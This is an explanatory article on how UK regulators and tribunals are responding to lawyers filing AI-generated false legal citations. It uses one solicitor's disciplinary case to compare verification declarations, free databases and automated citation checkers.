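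The SRA leaves lawyers and their firms to decide how to check AI output. JMW's *SRA AI warning notice*, a commentary from a law firm that advises solicitors under investigation, recommends a list of approved tools, training with real examples of AI errors, and a rule that lawyers verify cases, citations, quotations and legal points against authoritative sources. It also advises firms to record their checks. These records don't catch errors, but they help a firm answer the questions JMW expects the SRA to ask, such as who used the tool and who checked the result.

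The SRA says reliance on AI "would not be a suitable defence" for a lawyer who puts false citations before a court. The Tribunal took much the same view of Kumar without relying on the SRA's notice, which appeared five months after he filed the Answer. A lawyer who makes the same mistake now will find it harder to plead, as Kumar did, that he knew of no recent warnings. The SRA says anyone who fails to have proper regard to the notice risks disciplinary action.

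The SRA's notice would not have settled the argument about Kumar's status, though, because it is about AI in "the provision of legal services", and a lawyer who defends himself is not obviously providing a service to anyone.

In June 2026, the SRA also expanded its supervision guidance to cover AI, according to New Law Journal's *SRA sounds warning over AI misuse as reports & investigations mount*. According to the SRA's summary, supervision must suit the risk and complexity of the work, and supervisors remain accountable for the work they supervise. A supervisor can catch any kind of false citation, but only by opening the judgments, which Hussain did not do at AML Legal.

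The Law Society, which represents solicitors but no longer regulates them, has its own guidance, *Generative AI: the essentials*. JMW describes it as balanced advice on when AI is suitable, what safeguards a firm needs and how to check the output. In October 2026 the Law Society added that solicitors must maintain their professional competence and are accountable when they use AI, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*. This repeats the SRA's position. The Law Society's vice president, Brett Dixon, had welcomed the warning notice in August but said the SRA would need to keep providing "swift and clear guidance" as the technology changed.

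### The Upper Tribunal's declaration

The Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber, which heard the cases of Muhammad Mujeebur Rahman, Mohammed and Rasheed, has gone further and changed its paperwork. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools* (2026) describes the new claim form for judicial review, the procedure for challenging the legality of an official decision. The legal representative must now confirm, in a signed statement of truth, that every authority in the form or its attachments:

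- exists;
- can be located using the citation given; and
- supports the proposition of law for which it is cited.

A representative who signs this and has cited false authorities should expect a referral to the regulator. The tribunal plans similar changes to its other forms and directions.

The third part is the most valuable. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* mentions only the confirmation that the authorities exist, and that alone would do little to prevent errors like Kumar's. The declaration does not cover the accuracy of quotations, so a lawyer could misquote a case that supports his point and still sign truthfully.

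The declaration also applies regardless of how the error arose. Rasheed blamed an outdated precedent, blogs and a trainee's personal notes, but the judges said the cause did not matter because he should have made sure someone checked the document. They thought a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses his own, since the supervisor also fails to train the junior.

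But a signature does not prove that anyone has read the cases. Rasheed signed a statement of truth on the old form, and the authorities in it were still false. Kumar assured the Tribunal in June that the submissions in his Answer were now "properly verified", although he had apparently never amended it. The new form is likely to work better than a general assurance because it has three specific questions for the person signing, who can still look up the answers at that point.

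Judges published the decision announcing the new form in February 2026, a few weeks before Kumar filed the Answer. As an immigration specialist, he might have been expected to notice it. But if he was representing himself, the form would not have bound him even in that tribunal, because the declaration is for legal representatives.

### Proposals for the civil courts

The Civil Justice Council, an official body that advises on the civil courts, spent much of 2026 considering whether lawyers should have to declare their use of AI. Its interim report, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), describes several foreign rules, which ask for rather different things:

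| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | False citations it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas, local rule | Anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI | Disclose this on the first page | None directly |
| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2025 order | Lawyers and people representing themselves who use generative AI | Name the tool, identify the AI-generated passages and certify that they have verified every citation | Invented cases and wrong references, and misdescribed cases if the filer reads them |
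| Supreme Court of New South Wales, practice note | Authors who use AI for written submissions | Verify that all authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant | Invented cases and wrong references, and some misdescribed cases |

The main argument for disclosure is that it shows the judge and the other side where to look for false citations. The Civil Justice Council thought a declaration by someone without a lawyer might at least alert the court to possibly fictitious material. Practitioners writing in Local Government Lawyer expected AI misuse to continue "unless, or until, regulatory change is implemented".

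The Civil Justice Council noted, as an argument against disclosure, that AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so it may soon be difficult to tell when a lawyer has used it. A rule would also need to define which uses count. Few people want lawyers to declare that they used a spellchecker, but the working group could not agree on whether AI in legal research products was a concern. It feared that declarations would lead to more questions for the court and more delay. For lawyers' documents, it preferred that a named lawyer take professional responsibility for the contents.

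Some people may not know they have something to disclose. An immigration adviser in one Upper Tribunal case suggested that he had picked up a non-existent authority by accidentally using the "AI mode" of a Google search.

The argument against requiring disclosure of AI use is stronger, at least for lawyers. A label on Kumar's Answer might have prompted the SRA to check it before 8 April, but it would not have corrected the citations. A rule requiring the author to confirm the citations addresses the errors directly, including those that come from a search engine or a careless trainee.

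The Civil Justice Council made 15 recommendations in its final report in October 2026. It rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case (which set out each side's case), skeleton arguments (written outlines of legal argument) and similar documents, as well as a duty to name the tools they used (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*). It also decided against making parties ask for permission to use AI (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). Most of this was predictable from July, when the working group published its consultation results and called lawyers' existing duties "sufficient" for such documents (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*).

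Witnesses and experts would have to make declarations about AI, because a court needs to know whose words and opinions it is reading. These declarations would protect evidence but rarely catch a false citation.

The recommendation most relevant to citations is a new practice direction, which would supplement the civil courts' procedural rules. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) quotes the proposal that the direction should "consolidate and clarify" the courts' existing approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility, and explain the existing sanctions. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft it. None of these accounts mentions a three-part confirmation like the Upper Tribunal's. The committee could still include one without contradicting the report, because confirming that a case supports a point involves no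 statement about AI.

Even then, the practice direction would not automatically cover a document like Kumar's Answer, because the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal has its own procedural rules. Its judgment in Kumar set no filing requirement for AI-drafted documents, and the tribunal appears not to have proposed one since. It could fairly easily copy the Upper Tribunal's declaration into its standard directions, and should extend it to lawyers who represent themselves.

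### The three questions applied to Kumar's Answer

Kumar could have answered all three of the Upper Tribunal's questions about his authorities without paying for a database.

He could have started by entering each neutral citation in the National Archives' free collection of judgments and comparing the parties' names in the result with those in his draft. His citation for *James* would have led him to an intellectual property dispute. A search for the parties' names would then have shown him that the case was real and given him the correct citation. BAILII, another free collection, is worth checking if a judgment seems to be missing.

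The third question requires reading. For *Chan* and *James*, the last column of this table uses the points Kumar made in the April email.

| Authority | Exists? | Found at the citation in the Answer? | Supports the point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chan* | Yes | No | No |
| *James* | Yes | No | No, close to the opposite |
| *Day* | Yes | Yes | No, sanction was not in issue |
| *Baxendale-Walker* | Yes | Yes | No, the fairness discussed was about costs |

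Checking only that the cases existed would have flagged none of the four. Checking the citations as well would have caught the errors in *Chan* and *James*, which the Tribunal regarded as minor. These are the quickest checks, but they would have missed the problems with *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker*. The Tribunal found that Kumar's submissions on those two cases were not properly arguable and treated this as a separate breach of the Code.

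Searching a judgment for key words is faster than reading it and sometimes works. In *Baxendale-Walker*, a search for "fairness" finds two passages, both about costs. In *James*, this method would be misleading, because a search for "mental health issues" finds so many passages that a hurried reader could easily conclude the case helps a lawyer with depression.

As a rough estimate, checking that four cases exist and are cited correctly takes about ten minutes, and searching for the quoted words takes another ten. Finding and reading the relevant parts might take 20 minutes each for *Chan* and *Baxendale-Walker* and 40 minutes each for *James* and *Day*. The whole check would take about two hours and 20 minutes. Reading all four judgments in full could take most of a working day.

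Kumar had up to nine weeks between the SRA's first statement and his Answer. The judgment records no deadline that forced him to reply to the SRA's email by the next day. He also had the easier option of leaving out the cases and just describing his health and circumstances.

### People without lawyers

Two and a half hours is not much to ask of someone with legal training. People without it can still answer the first two questions easily if they know that free databases exist, but they may be unable to answer the third. The judiciary's guidance of October 2025, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, accepts that people without lawyers rarely have the skills to verify what a chatbot tells them, and that the chatbot may be their only source of advice. If a judge suspects that someone without a lawyer has used a chatbot, the judge may ask what checks that person made, and should tell them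 that they are responsible for what they submit. Judges may also ask lawyers to confirm that they have independently verified their citations.

A High Court judge allowed litigants who won without a lawyer to recover the £1,488 they had spent on a subscription to an AI legal research tool (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*). The ruling may encourage people to use something better than a free chatbot, but they must pay for it first and can expect the money back only if they win.

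The Civil Justice Council wants guidance for litigants in person to be considered "as a matter of urgency". Sir Colin Birss, who chaired its working group and is the incoming Master of the Rolls, has also suggested a strict page limit for people setting out their own cases. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that he was thinking of judges struggling with AI-drafted claims. A shorter document usually has fewer citations to check, although a page limit does not itself verify them.

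### Opponents and automated checkers

In practice the other side often does the checking. The SRA had a barrister and still took 27 days to find Kumar's errors. An opponent without a lawyer would probably not have noticed them, and in an urgent application made without notice, the other side has no chance to check. The judge is then the last check. The Upper Tribunal complained that searching for non-existent cases is a "fool's errand" that takes judges' time away from other people's cases.

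Software could do part of this work. The simplest kind checks each case name and number against a database. It would have flagged Kumar's references for *Chan* and *James* in seconds, but not the other two.

A language model with access to the judgments can also attempt the third question. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with search caught 84% of planted false citations. If it had caught each of Kumar's four authorities at that rate, independently of the others, it would have caught all four only about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). But the chance of missing all four would have been less than one in a thousand, and a single warning should make a lawyer read the rest. The model also raised many false alarms, so a lawyer would still have had to open the judgments to see which warnings were right. Newer models may well do better. A lawyer who uses a model this way should give it the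 real judgment, ask for the paragraph that supports the point, and read that paragraph himself.

### Whether warnings and penalties reduce false citations

There is no good evidence yet that these checks stop false citations. The Upper Tribunal reported a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025, after both *Ayinde* and the Law Society's updated guidance. Lee's tracker of UK cases has kept growing since then. Kumar himself received a direct warning that referred him to *Ayinde*, and he repeated his mistake within a day.

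The number of reported cases could rise even if warnings made each lawyer more careful, because more lawyers and litigants were using AI and judges had learned to look for its errors. The counts are also uncertain. In March 2026, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put the number of reported cases in England and Wales at around fifty, while Lee's tracker listed 38 for the whole UK. Nobody knows how many documents drafted with AI contained no false citations, so the rate of false citations cannot be calculated.

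The Upper Tribunal's new form allows a better test. Tribunal staff could check a random sample of judicial review claims from before and after the change, and compare them with claims in a court that still uses an ordinary statement of truth. If false citations fell much further in the Upper Tribunal, the form's declaration would be the likely reason. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.
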